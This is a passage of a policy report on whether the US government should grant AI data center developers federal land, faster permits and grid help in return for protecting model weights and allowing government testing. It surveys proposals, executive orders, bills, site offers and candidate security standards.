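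The Data Center Coalition, a trade association for companies that own, operate or lease data centers, submitted comments to the Energy Department. Its *DCC Comments on the Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025) estimated that a categorical exclusion could speed up development by as much as three years. The Coalition also wanted 99-year leases. On security, it warned that FedRAMP approval takes 12 to 18 months on average and could shut out companies that do not already have it.

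This warning is fair, but the requirement would exclude newcomers mainly if they had to meet it before bidding. The Coalition put the usual construction time for a data center at 18 to 24 months, so a company could often finish the FedRAMP process while it was building. The Coalition asked the department to make its security requirements clear and speed up approval, not to drop them.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, supports both energy deregulation and a stronger government testing body, but treats them as separate tasks. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (March 2026), Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood argued that a small office tracking AI trends could have foreseen the energy shortage and started deregulation years earlier. They also wanted Congress to establish CAISI, the testing body, in law and increase its funding. CAISI would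 then be less vulnerable to a change of administration and would not have to wait for a company to want federal land. But it would still need access to models, and funding alone would not oblige companies to provide it.

The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, was closer to IFP's position. CNAS (2025) recommended that the Energy Department open its land to AI companies, streamline permits and prioritize security when choosing sites. A well-chosen site can make a building easier to guard, but the tenant's networks and staff need protection too.

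### Conditions to protect ratepayers and the environment

The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, opposes the trade altogether. Its *Restrict Data Centers on Federal Land* argues that AI has brought no clear public benefit and that little justifies giving public land to private technology firms. The institute also counts a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will power Microsoft's data centers, as one of the government's favors to the industry. It urges Washington not to bail the industry out.

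If Congress will not ban data centers on federal land, AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* sets out what it should require instead:

- Public research institutions would own and run the data centers, and could not use them for weapons research, policing or fossil-fuel extraction, among other things.
- A project that drew on local water or regional power lines would need state and local approval.
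- Data centers would go through state utility proceedings, including an analysis of the costs to local ratepayers.
- All their electricity would come from new renewable sources, at every hour of the year. Nuclear power and diesel backup generators would not be allowed.
- Operators would pay the equivalent of the state and local taxes that they avoid by being on federal land.
- They would report every month to a federal agency responsible for enforcement.

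AI Now's proposal does not require developers to protect model weights or let the government test models. Its public-ownership rule would end the bargain with private developers, because they could not own the data center. The other conditions, which would differ greatly in cost, could still go into an ordinary lease.

Protecting ratepayers would be one of the cheapest conditions to meet. Electricity is a small share of what an AI data center costs, and Anthropic has already accepted that developers should pay for transmission. The tax payment could cost far more, since it would cover computer equipment as well as property. The Data Center Coalition says that more than 35 states give data center equipment favorable tax treatment and that companies consider this critical when choosing a location. The energy rule is stricter than the one in Biden's order, which allowed nuclear power and gas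 plants with carbon capture. The proposed rule would probably prevent companies from building a 5-gigawatt training site on the timetable they want.

AI Now and IFP disagree most directly about local approval. IFP likes federal land partly because local governments have little say there, while AI Now wants Congress to restore their say. Congress could do this because it has full authority over federal land, and it has made federal facilities follow state rules before, in the Clean Air Act. But if a county could block a project, a company would lose one of its main reasons for choosing a federal site, and the government would have less to offer in return for security.

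### Offers from abroad

American proposals also have to compete with power offered abroad. IFP described Gulf governments attracting AI companies with cheap fossil fuels and sovereign wealth funds that can pay construction costs upfront. Forecasters expected data centers in the United Arab Emirates to triple their power use between 2022 and 2026. The US government has some leverage over these projects through its export controls on advanced chips, which it extended in 2023 to 43 more countries, many in the Middle East. It can therefore use chip exports to impose conditions on foreign data centers, which it can't do through federal leases.

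OpenAI offers foreign governments its own exchange, called OpenAI for Countries. According to Park, OpenAI helps a country build data centers and support AI start-ups, and the country invests in Stargate, OpenAI's data center program. In its September blueprint, OpenAI said such alliances would promote common standards for data security and privacy, but did not mention protecting model weights.

The table compares the main proposals.

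| Proposer | Benefit | Condition | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | Faster permits, priority equipment orders, loans | Security against the most sophisticated attackers | Security agencies test defenses; no single certifier named |
| Anthropic | Federal leases, faster reviews and grid connections | None on model security, testing or reporting | Nobody |
| OpenAI, September 2025 | Faster grid connections | Lower electricity use at peak times | Not specified |
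| Lehane for OpenAI, October 2025 | Exemption from state laws on frontier models | Voluntary partnership with CAISI | CAISI |
| Data Center Coalition | Faster reviews, 99-year leases | None proposed; any security rules should be clear | Not specified |
| AI Now Institute | Use of federal land | Public ownership, renewable power, ratepayer and tax protections | State and local authorities; a federal agency |

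## What did the 2025 AI Action Plan keep of the bargain?

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, the day it revoked Biden's order. The plan contains most parts of the bargain. It recommends faster permits, federal land for data centers, standards for facilities that can withstand foreign intelligence services, and help for AI companies in protecting their technology. But it makes none of these a condition of another, so a company can get the permits and the land without doing anything to protect its model weights.

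The plan consists of recommendations to federal agencies and binds no company. Executive Order 14318 put the permitting part into effect the day the plan was released. The main presidential directive on the security part, a memorandum called NSPM-11, followed eleven months later.

### Permits "while Guaranteeing Security"

The infrastructure chapter of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* opens with a section that promises streamlined permitting "while Guaranteeing Security". In the full text, which the AI policy database AGORA reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that phrase means something much narrower than IFP's trade.

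Six of the section's seven recommendations are about speed. The plan recommends that agencies create categorical exclusions for data centers, put more projects through FAST-41, cut back regulations under the main environmental laws, and find federal land suitable for large sites. It also recommends that they consider a nationwide Clean Water Act permit that would let a developer start work without notifying the government first.

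The remaining recommendation is for agencies to maintain security guardrails that "prohibit adversaries from inserting sensitive inputs to this infrastructure". Under it, the country's AI computing should be built on American products, and the energy and telecommunications systems that support it should contain no software or hardware from foreign adversaries. The worry is that equipment such as a network switch could give an adversary hidden access.

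This protects model weights only indirectly. A tampered switch is one way to copy a model, so keeping such equipment out helps, but it doesn't protect against a bribed employee, a stolen password or an unpatched American server. The plan also doesn't tell agencies to refuse a permit to a company that uses the wrong equipment, so even this limited security is not clearly a condition of the faster permit.

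### High-security data centers for the government

A later section of the plan covers data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. These must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", a requirement close to RAND's description of SL5. The plan recommends that the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST write new technical standards for them with industry's help. It also recommends that agencies make more use of classified computing.

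Biden's order provided for leases that could include security terms, but it set no target for how strong the security should be. The Action Plan sets one only for facilities that handle the government's own sensitive data. A commercial developer training its next model on federal land would not have to meet the new standards unless its lease required it, and the plan does not suggest adding that requirement to leases.

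The wording leaves a gap even for government work, because it covers only the data centers where models "are deployed". Bill Anderson-Samways of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argued that contractors should also have to train and fine-tune models at secure sites. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a task. Without this requirement, an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model at an ordinary data center before the government moves it to a secure one.

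The plan's chapter on innovation recommends that defense, homeland security and intelligence agencies, along with CAISI, work with leading developers to help companies protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. Of the plan's recommendations, this comes closest to protecting commercial models, but companies have no duty to accept the help, and it is not linked to permits.

The administration is willing to attach conditions to federal support. The plan would limit some federal AI funding for states whose AI regulations might make the money less effective. It would also create a program to promote exports of American AI, in which agencies help arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". IFP wanted a similar conditional benefit for data centers in the United States, although the plan does not specify whether the export requirements would cover model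 weights.

For domestic chip factories, by contrast, the plan tells the Commerce Department to remove "all extraneous policy requirements" from projects funded under the CHIPS Act. That Act is the best precedent for attaching security terms to federal support. The department might well regard the Act's security terms as essential and keep them. Still, an administration that considers most conditions on industrial subsidies unnecessary is unlikely to add a demanding new one to a permit.

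### Who qualifies under Executive Order 14318

The order that the White House issued alongside the plan gives faster treatment to "qualifying projects". These can be data centers or the things they depend on, including power plants, transmission lines and chip factories. A project needs to meet only one of four tests:

- Its sponsor has committed at least $500 million in capital spending.
- It adds more than 100 megawatts of electric load.
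- It "protects national security".
- The Secretary of Defense, the Interior, Commerce or Energy designates it.

The tests hardly matter for data centers. The order defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work, so any project that fits the definition also passes the second test. A new frontier data center would almost certainly need that much, since companies now plan them in gigawatts.

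The government could have used the national security test to require security, for example by deciding that a data center counts as protecting national security only if the models inside are secure. But no company would need to meet that standard when it can qualify on size instead.

The benefits are broad. The Commerce Department must set up a financial support program, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and promises to buy a project's output. Wildlife agencies must consider the typical effects of ten years of construction at the chosen federal sites together, instead of project by project. The Environmental Protection Agency must help speed up permits on private as well as federal land, whereas most of Biden's offer was useful only to companies that wanted a federal site.

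The order also makes federal funding less likely to trigger environmental review. NEPA already exempts financial aid when the agency has little control over how the recipient uses it. The order tells agencies to presume they have little control whenever the aid is less than half of a project's total cost. A $4.9 billion federal loan toward a $10 billion data center, for example, would not normally trigger a review by itself. IFP had hoped to get around NEPA with an untested reading of the Defense Production Act, while the order relies on an exception already in NEPA. A project that needs a federal lease could still face a review for that reason.

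The order's operative sections mention security twice. Agencies must identify existing financial support that could help qualifying projects, "consistent with the protection of national security", and leases on military bases are subject to "security and force protection considerations". The second phrase is about protecting the base. The first might allow an agency to refuse a loan to a company with careless security, but it doesn't require the agency to check the company's security. The order also leaves out the Action Plan's restriction on adversaries' equipment.

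Agencies could still add security terms, since Trump's order directs them to offer "appropriate" authorizations for federal sites and leaves the details to them. But a Secretary has to decide to add those terms, whereas Biden's order made them the default and let a Secretary drop them for good reason.

Jenny Marron, also of IAPS, pointed out that the three executive orders released with the plan covered only the parts of it that promote and accelerate American AI. She asked whether the security parts would also get orders.

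### NSPM-11's offer to "willing" companies

The White House gave a partial answer in June 2026 with its *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum on AI and national security. The new memorandum is mostly about getting the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, but two of its instructions are relevant to the bargain.

The first gave officials 90 days to write a roadmap for the government's own access to computing power. The roadmap should include "advanced AI computing facilities with the appropriate high security requirements" and a range for testing AI in national security work. The government is a customer for secure data centers, as in Nevo's proposal, and it would have to find the funding.

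The second gave the Defense and Energy Secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. The government could share threat intelligence, help vet employees, take part in mock attacks and strengthen data center security. It could also join research that companies cannot do alone.

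This is close to what IFP wanted the government to contribute to its bargain. The other half of the bargain is missing, because companies get no faster permit for accepting the help and lose nothing by refusing it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the memorandum accordingly says it "offers" these partnerships.

Free help lowers a company's security costs but does less to reduce the delay and inconvenience. The companies most worried about falling behind have the most reason to decline it, and those that volunteer may be the ones that already take security seriously.

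NSPM-11 contains one firm condition, but it applies to government contracts. Vendors must not be able to disable or significantly change an AI system the military relies on without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this or the memorandum's other policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The threat of losing contracts has some weight because the Defense Department had announced agreements with eight leading AI companies the month before. The administration was therefore prepared to use its buying power to control suppliers' behavior, but here it was worried about suppliers cutting off the military rather than about theft.

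The roadmap was due in September 2026 and the partnerships in October. As of early December, no public version of the roadmap or announcement of partnerships under the memorandum seems to be available. This is weak evidence that the agencies missed their deadlines, because the memorandum does not require them to publish either and some of the work may be classified.

The agencies have been active on related problems. The memorandum mentions distillation as a threat, and in September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused Chinese companies of it and recommended countermeasures to industry. The NSA had also taken a key role in a new voluntary program for testing models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), although its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

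The government may have gained more influence this way than the word "voluntary" suggests. On December 6, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. It also reported that the administration had asked companies to pause work on mathematics that could help break encryption, partly because intelligence officials feared China might steal it. VandeHei attributes little of this to named sources. If the report is right, the government is already getting some of the access that a bargain was supposed to provide, although VandeHei notes that the companies still handle their own security.

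### What agencies had delivered by August 2026

The best overall account of progress is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank. It gives the status of the plan's 103 recommendations as of August 27, 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
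| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

Agencies had thus finished or partly carried out 61 of the 103, or 59%. The top category requires only a completed "administrative output", such as publishing guidance or opening a program. In infrastructure, the Wilson Center found the most visible progress in permitting and selecting federal sites, but no completed data centers, delivered megawatts or measurable reductions in permitting time that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed the general difficulty of building in America more than the administration.

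The security side had produced less that outsiders could inspect. NIST had an initial draft, SP 800-239, on threats to AI data centers, and the audit described only what NSPM-11 directed agencies to do. Some of the 33 recommendations that the auditors could not verify may involve secret work, so the public record could understate progress on security. But the permitting program was already accepting projects, and any company that received its permits while the NIST draft was unfinished had no final standard to meet.

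### Bills in Congress

Congress could create the link that the president left out, but no bill introduced by early December 2026 seems to offer permits, power or land in return for protecting models or letting the government test them. Several bills include only one side of the trade or use the same structure for another purpose.

In July 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed two bills that came close to combining both halves of the bargain. The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) analyzed them together. The Secure AI Act would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Developers that refused would face fines of at least $100,000 a day. The NSA could advise developers on threats but could not block a release or require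 fixes.

Unlike a trade, this mandate would bind every developer of a covered model, whether or not the developer wanted federal help. It would also give the government its own copy of the weights, which would need protection too.

Warner's other bill, on data centers, does make a tax break conditional. Bonus depreciation currently lets businesses deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately instead of over several years. The bill would generally deny this to AI data centers unless they earned a gold or platinum rating under LEED, a certification for green buildings, or met an equivalent standard. At the 21% federal corporate rate, a company that deducted $10 billion of equipment at once would pay $2.1 billion less tax that year, though its later deductions would be smaller.

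Congress could attach a security condition to the same tax break. This would reach data centers on private land that need little from the federal government, which faster permits would not. But a security condition would need a standard as easy to check as LEED, which already has a rating system and people to apply it.

Senator Bernie Sanders took almost the reverse approach in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centers until Congress passed laws with several protections, including federal approval of AI products before release. This ties construction to testing more tightly than any other bill here, but the ban would cover the whole country, so a company could not earn permission to build by letting the government test its models.

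Sanders's bill would also let the Energy Department make future permits depend on compliance with the moratorium and its reporting rules. The required reports cover matters such as water, wages, noise and electricity, but not how operators protect model weights. The bill would also ban exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws, making it harder for companies to build abroad instead.

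The moratorium divided Democrats. Warner called it "idiocy" and said it would let China move faster, according to Latin Times. Senator John Fetterman also opposed it.

Other proposals deal with speed and security separately. The Protect American AI Act, a Republican bill, would limit lawsuits that aim to halt data center permits (Davidson, *House Judiciary sets vote on data center lawsuit bill*, 2026). The House Judiciary Committee scheduled a vote on the bill, then postponed it (Bloomberg Government, *AI Data Center Permit Bill Vote Delayed by House Judiciary Panel*, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive described a House AI bill that would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, examine how well companies protect model weights, which would at least give legislators a better idea of what to ask for.

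The White House has also asked Congress for faster permits, but in return it wants companies to pay for electricity, a cost that voters notice more easily than the theft of a model. E&E News reported that Google, Amazon and other signatories of a "ratepayer protection pledge," which Trump announced in March 2026, agreed to supply or pay for their own power, and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Congress should write the pledge into law.

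Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, according to the law firm WilmerHale. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress begins, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. In July, King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass before the new Congress but that the issues might carry over into 2027.

The change probably helps mandates like Warner's more than a trade. Still, Trump can veto either, and a bill that combined the permits he wants with the oversight many Democrats want would have a better chance of being signed. Republicans were already more eager than Democrats for faster permitting at a House hearing in February (Davidson, 2026, *Lawmakers split on speeding up data center permitting*). That leaves room for a deal, but Democrats may prefer to use their leverage on electricity prices and local approval.

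## How much time can federal help save, and what do current site offers require?

There is still no public evidence, in the Wilson Center's audit or elsewhere, that federal help has brought an AI data center into operation sooner. The programs are young and may yet save time. For now, anyone estimating the time saved has to start with a project's delays and work out which of them the government can shorten.

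Federal help saves the most time when it shortens the longest delay. Suppose a developer applies on the same day for a permit that takes 18 months and a grid connection that takes five years. Halving the permit time wouldn't open the data center any sooner, because it would still have to wait five years for power. Cutting a year from the connection could let it open a year earlier.

### Federal land

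A developer that uses a federal site doesn't have to assemble a large plot and can often avoid zoning disputes. The Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offered two areas at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, totaling about 245 acres. Local zoning would not apply to the area beside the national laboratory, although the developer would have to coordinate with local officials. The second area is surrounded by non-federal land, and the department expected projects there to fit local industrial zoning.

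Federal land can also come with restrictions that few private sites have. Part of the second Oak Ridge area is the footprint of K-25, a uranium plant from the Manhattan Project that was a mile from end to end. The footprint is now part of a national historical park, and existing agreements limit its use to commemoration. The parties could amend the agreements, but the department presumed that a data center there would have to convey the scale of the old building. The groundwater under part of the area is contaminated, and a tenant would need the department's approval to dig.

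Accepting one federal benefit can disqualify a project from another. The department's loan office can finance up to 80% of the eligible costs of an energy project, but the law generally bars its loan guarantees for projects that receive certain other federal support. A project on leased federal land can still qualify if the tenant pays fair market value entirely in cash. A tenant that got cheap land in return for good security might therefore lose access to a loan guarantee.

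### How far the site offers have got

The Energy Department invited proposals for its four chosen sites between early September and the end of October 2025. The deadlines below for those sites come from Perkins Coie, and CoStar's *Pentagon’s real estate mission* describes the Army's two projects.

| Site | Proposals due | Developer chosen to negotiate or build | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho National Laboratory | November 7, 2025 | None announced, it seems | None |
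| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | December 1, 2025 | None | None |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Early December 2025 | Amentum, July 2026 | None announced |
| Paducah, Kentucky | January 30, 2026 | Brookfield, July 2026 | Construction complete in 2031 |
| Fort Bliss, Texas (Army) | Not reported | Carlyle, March 2026 | First operation by fiscal 2027 |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah (Army) | Not reported | CyrusOne, March 2026 | First operation by 2029 |

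At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department hoped to finish negotiating a lease within 90 days of the deadline. At Savannah River, the government took more than seven months just to choose a company to negotiate with. World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026) described a plan for a 1-gigawatt data center with 2 gigawatts of its own generation, starting with natural gas and moving to advanced nuclear power. A month later, the Wilson Center noted that the lease, permits, and safety and security reviews were still to come. In December, Van Brimmer's *Savannah River draws water-thirsty AI data centers on GA-SC border* (2026) still called the site a "future home for data centers".

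In the Oak Ridge solicitation, the department expected a data center to need six to 18 months of preparation after the lease and then one to two years of construction, a schedule it called "aggressive, yet achievable". If Amentum signed a lease at the end of 2026 and kept to that schedule, its data center would open roughly between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The department's original goal was to have data centers open at its sites by the end of 2027.

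Paducah will miss that goal by more than three years. ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026) described a $100 billion complex with 1.8 gigawatts of data center capacity. NextEra Energy would build 2 gigawatts of gas generation and a large battery system to support it. State utility regulators must still approve the power agreement, even though the site is on federal land.

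The other two sites have made less progress. Pounds's *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* reported that by August 2026 the department was not accepting the proposals it had requested for Oak Ridge and had turned its attention to Kentucky and Ohio. In Idaho, the department had offered up to 100,000 acres, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*. Mondaq reported that a selection there was expected on December 19, 2025, but the department does not appear to have announced one.

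Portsmouth in Ohio, another former uranium plant, has moved fastest, according to Latitude Media. It was on the department's list of 16 sites but not among the four it chose first. SB Energy and SoftBank plan 10 gigawatts of data centers there and as much new generation, mostly from gas. They also plan $4.2 billion of transmission work, which SB Energy has promised to pay for, according to Data Center Frontier's *Build Fast, Pay Your Way* (2026). A developer with that much money might have moved quickly on private land too, so Portsmouth's lead is weak evidence for the value of a federal site.

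The military's offers are at an earlier stage than their target dates suggest. The Army chose its two developers conditionally and was still negotiating with them when CoStar reported on the projects. If Carlyle has computers running at Fort Bliss by the end of September 2027, that will be about 18 months after its selection, which would be very quick. In April 2026, the Air Force offered another 4,700 acres at three bases in Alaska, with proposals due at the end of June.

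### Why a federal lease can add a review

A company that leases federal land may have to wait for a NEPA review that it could have avoided on private land. At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department could finish the review before signing a lease, or sign a conditional lease first and cancel it if it decided against the project after the review. During the review, the tenant could normally design the data center and apply for permits, but not break ground.

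The review therefore adds little delay if the tenant would have spent those months on design and permits anyway. It delays construction when a developer has its equipment and money ready and could otherwise start building.

Earlier studies can shorten the review. The department completed an environmental assessment of the K-25 area in 2011 and found that a range of industrial uses would have no significant impact. A project that fits those uses might need little or no further study under NEPA. The land beside the laboratory had no such assessment to build on. The time a lease can save therefore depends on the site, and old industrial land that an agency has already studied may be the best the government can offer.

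Avoiding a new review may save time, but it can also prompt an appeal. The Bureau of Land Management approved a data center on 81 acres of public land near Boulder City, Nevada, previously set aside for solar panels. Local officials and environmental groups have appealed, arguing that the bureau bypassed the normal review by reusing an old solar permit.

In *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land*, Perkins Coie lawyers Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) warn that before leasing land, agencies must weigh their own mission, environmental effects and the interests of local communities and tribes. They conclude that building on federal land might take longer than the rapid growth of data centers allows. Their conclusion is a judgment, but the record at the Energy Department's four sites supports it so far.

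### FAST-41 coverage

FAST-41 addresses the delay caused by federal agencies working one after another. Three federal permits that each take a year would take three years in sequence, but one year if the agencies worked at the same time. A project that needs only one federal permit saves no time this way, although a published timetable may still make the agency more punctual and reassure investors.

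Coverage is likely to be most useful to a large campus that has to deal with several agencies because it crosses wetlands or needs new transmission lines. It does not affect a county's zoning decision or relieve a utility's shortage of capacity.

Executive Order 14318 created a way for qualifying projects to enter the program. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watt's Next?*, the federal permitting council can first designate a project as a "transparency project", and the developer can then seek full coverage.

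On April 2, 2026, the council announced the first data center with full coverage, an expansion of QTS's campus in Richmond. The Portsmouth project, called the PORTS Technology Campus, followed. The Wilson Center concluded in August that the two cases show agencies using the process but do not yet establish that it shortens permitting. The council would have to compare covered projects with similar ones outside the program to establish that, and two projects a few months old are not enough for the comparison.

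### Categorical exclusions

A categorical exclusion can save more time than FAST-41 because it removes the full NEPA review instead of organizing it. The only sizable estimate of this benefit is the Data Center Coalition's figure of up to three years saved. The coalition is a trade association that was asking for the exclusion, so its estimate is best read as an upper limit.

At Oak Ridge, the Energy Department would first check whether one of its own exclusions, or one adopted from another agency, covered the project. If none did, it would choose the level of review based on how significant the environmental effects were likely to be. A tenant with an exclusion would still have to comply with laws on historic sites and contaminated land.

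A multi-gigawatt campus with its own gas plant is unlikely to qualify for an exclusion, because it would be hard to argue that its effects are small. Agencies could more safely use exclusions for parts of a project, such as the early steps IFP suggested or upgrades to existing equipment. The White House Council on Environmental Quality issued new guidance on exclusions in April 2026, but Data Center Frontier notes that it was not specific to data centers. None of the large projects in the table above has reported avoiding its review this way.

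### Faster connection to the grid

The wait for a grid connection is often the longest delay, so federal help could save the most time there. Anthropic hoped to halve that wait. A federal lease does little to shorten it directly. At Oak Ridge, the tenant would have had to find a connection point, reach an agreement with the utility and pay for everything. The Energy Department would have had no duty to upgrade its own equipment for the project. The government set a similar rule at Savannah River, according to World Nuclear News' *Data centres and energy proposals sought for Savannah River*.

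The main federal effort is at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission. It has required PJM, which runs the grid in much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, to write clear rules for data centers built beside power plants. By late August 2026, it had also ordered all six regional grid operators it oversees to justify or reform their rules for connecting large loads.

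An operator can answer that order by defending its existing rules, so faster connections are not guaranteed. Good rules can shorten the studies and settle who pays, which helps when paperwork or a cost dispute is causing the delay, but they cannot supply a missing transformer or power line. The order also does little for Savannah River, since much of the Southeast has no regional grid operator.

The Energy Department is offering about $1.9 billion for upgrades that include reconductoring, which replaces the cables on existing lines with ones that carry more power. This can add capacity without the long search for a new route. As of August, however, the Wilson Center had found no sign that utilities had added transmission capacity or connected customers faster as a result.

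Most developers on federal land plan to supply their own power, which is one reason they need so much space, but they then have to wait for turbines. The Oak Ridge solicitation allowed developers to run a first phase on grid power and add new generation in a later phase. This would get some computers running early if the local utility had power to spare.

### Is the site the easy part?

The Payne Institute, an energy policy center at the Colorado School of Mines, has made the most direct case for doubt. In *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, Bazilian and Owens (2026) argue that federal control of a site can remove one bottleneck but leaves the harder sequence of leasing, environmental review, power procurement, interconnection, financing and construction.

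The record mostly supports them. The Energy Department had found its sites by July 2025, but more than a year later its tenants were still working through the steps on that list. The first two steps, leasing and environmental review, can even take longer on federal land than on private.

Still, a good site can make the later steps easier. At Oak Ridge, high-voltage lines already cross the land beside the laboratory. If a site has room for a power plant, the developer can build one instead of waiting for grid power, and a site without a zoning dispute may be easier to finance. A tenant can also order equipment and arrange loans while the agency completes its review.

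Federal land is probably worth most when it comes with completed environmental studies and a realistic source of power, because a lease alone looks like too little in exchange for expensive security.

### What a tenant must do about security

The Oak Ridge solicitation detailed what the Energy Department wanted from a tenant. The department did not proceed with the proposals, so these terms never became a lease there. But it sought the same three types of project at all four sites, so leases elsewhere may well contain similar terms.

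| Subject | Oak Ridge terms | What they mainly protect |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber, physical and supply-chain security | The developer submits a security plan; the department can monitor it and require changes throughout the lease | The project and the federal site; possibly models |
| Physical access | The government may enter, require a fence and forbid structures that weaken site security | The federal site |
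| Personnel | No general vetting of staff; the department can exclude a person over foreign influence | The project |
| Foreign ownership | Majority US ownership and control; no participation by listed "entities of concern", such as Chinese military companies | The project |
| Foreign equipment and remote access | A possible clause requiring advance notice of certain equipment from countries of concern, and of remote access by their companies | The project; models indirectly |
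| Model weights | No specific term | Nothing |
| Model testing | No term | Nothing |

The security plan is the most promising of these for protecting a model. It had to address the risks "associated with the Project", and the department intended to tailor it to the tenant's planned use of the site. If that included training a frontier model, the department could reasonably have treated theft of the weights as one of the risks. It could also have ended the lease over a serious risk the tenant failed to fix. This would give the government continuing leverage over the tenant, which a faster permit does not provide.

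The department did not make security a priority in choosing a tenant, however. It ranked five factors, and the two most important were the developer's finances and what the government would receive for the land. The security plan was one of 17 elements of the project plan, a factor that tied for last. The department could still reject a proposal that posed an unacceptable risk, so developers had to meet a minimum level of security, but they had little reason to exceed it.

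The solicitation also did not define the minimum. The final plan would be "based on existing standards", which the department did not name. Biden's order had the same weakness, but it at least required standards that covered model weights.

A second difficulty is that the tenant may not be the company that develops the AI model. Amentum is an engineering contractor, Brookfield and Carlyle are investment firms, and CyrusOne operates data centers. They would rent computing capacity to a company that develops frontier models, and that company might not sign the lease. At Oak Ridge, the developer had to describe who would use the data center and could not sublet without written approval. The department could have made its approval conditional on an AI company accepting security duties, but a customer that rents computers without subletting the building might not need approval.

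The ownership rules were much more precise. A tenant had to report changes in its disclosures about foreign connections within 15 business days. The department could also require advance notice of new investors, lenders or directors, and its decisions about foreign influence could not be appealed. These rules could keep a hostile government from buying access to the site, but they would not stop hackers with no stake in the project or a bribed employee of a fully American company.

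The Army's reported terms deal mostly with the land. Doran and colleagues describe leases of up to 50 years that require developers to complete environmental reviews, allow inspections and restore the site at the end. CoStar reports that the Air Force's Alaska offer also involves environmental review, along with limits that protect each base's mission. Neither account mentions model weights or testing. A base may already have a guarded perimeter, which would make physical theft harder. Not every federal site has one, though, and the area beside the Oak Ridge laboratory is outside the fence, with a state highway running through it.

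Stricter rules apply when the government leases out the land and also buys computing from the data center. Doran and colleagues list certification under the Pentagon's cybersecurity program for contractors, incident reporting, data-handling rules, and audits. These requirements come with the purchase contract, so a tenant that served only commercial customers could avoid them. They also exist mainly to protect the government's information, so they might not cover a company's own model.

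The Army prefers to take its rent in kind, for example as electricity, buildings or access to computing power, while the Air Force wants cash. The Army's preference could be useful in a bargain over AI models, because a landlord that can accept computing power as rent might also be able to accept access to AI models for evaluation. An agency would first have to check that its leasing law allows this, and the tenant could provide the access only if the model's owner agreed.

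## Which security standards could a contract name today?

The Energy Department wanted the Oak Ridge tenant to base its security plan on existing standards but did not name any. A standard is useful in a contract only if an outsider can check whether the company has met it. Several federal standards can be checked this way, so a lease signed today could name one. But their drafters did not have AI training in mind, and the standards meant for AI data centers are new or unfinished. For now, a government that wants to protect model weights would have to combine an established standard with clauses of its own.

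### Four established standards

IFP listed seven standards and sets of best practices for its Special Compute Zones. The four below suit a contract best, because the government can already check whether companies meet them. Two of them concern "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive government information that isn't classified.

| Standard | What it protects | Who checks, and how |
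|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The government's most sensitive unclassified data when it sits in a commercial cloud service | An independent assessor tests the service, the government decides whether to authorize it, and monitoring continues afterwards |
| CMMC Level 3, from the Pentagon's certification program for contractors | Controlled unclassified information that state-sponsored hackers are likely to want | Defense Department assessors, every three years, after the contractor has passed an outside assessment at Level 2 |
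| NIST SP 800-171 | Controlled unclassified information on the systems of companies and other non-federal organizations | The company itself or an outside assessor, depending on the contract; NIST issues no certificate |
| FIPS 140-3 | The hardware or software that encrypts data and holds the keys | An accredited laboratory tests the product, and NIST and its Canadian partner certify it |

FedRAMP High is probably the best starting point. Its requirements come from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalog of security measures, which covers staff, buildings and incident response as well as networks. Biden's order already used FedRAMP High as the standard for computing hardware on Defense Department land. The main drawback is the long wait for approval that the Data Center Coalition warned about.

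A contract could name one of these standards and still leave the weights unprotected. A company's commercial model is not normally controlled unclassified information, so a developer might pass a CMMC assessment by securing only the servers that hold its defense paperwork. FedRAMP assessors examine a particular cloud service, and the cluster that trained the model may not be part of it. A FIPS 140-3 certificate shows that an encryption product works properly, but a cluster normally has to decrypt the weights to train the model, so an intruder who reaches its working memory during training could read them unencrypted.

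The contract could solve the first two problems by stating that the assessment covers the weights and every system that holds them. It would still rely on measures designed for other purposes. IFP considered its list incomplete and wanted NIST to identify what FIPS 140-3 and similar standards lack when applied to AI chips and networks.

### Where they fail in a training cluster

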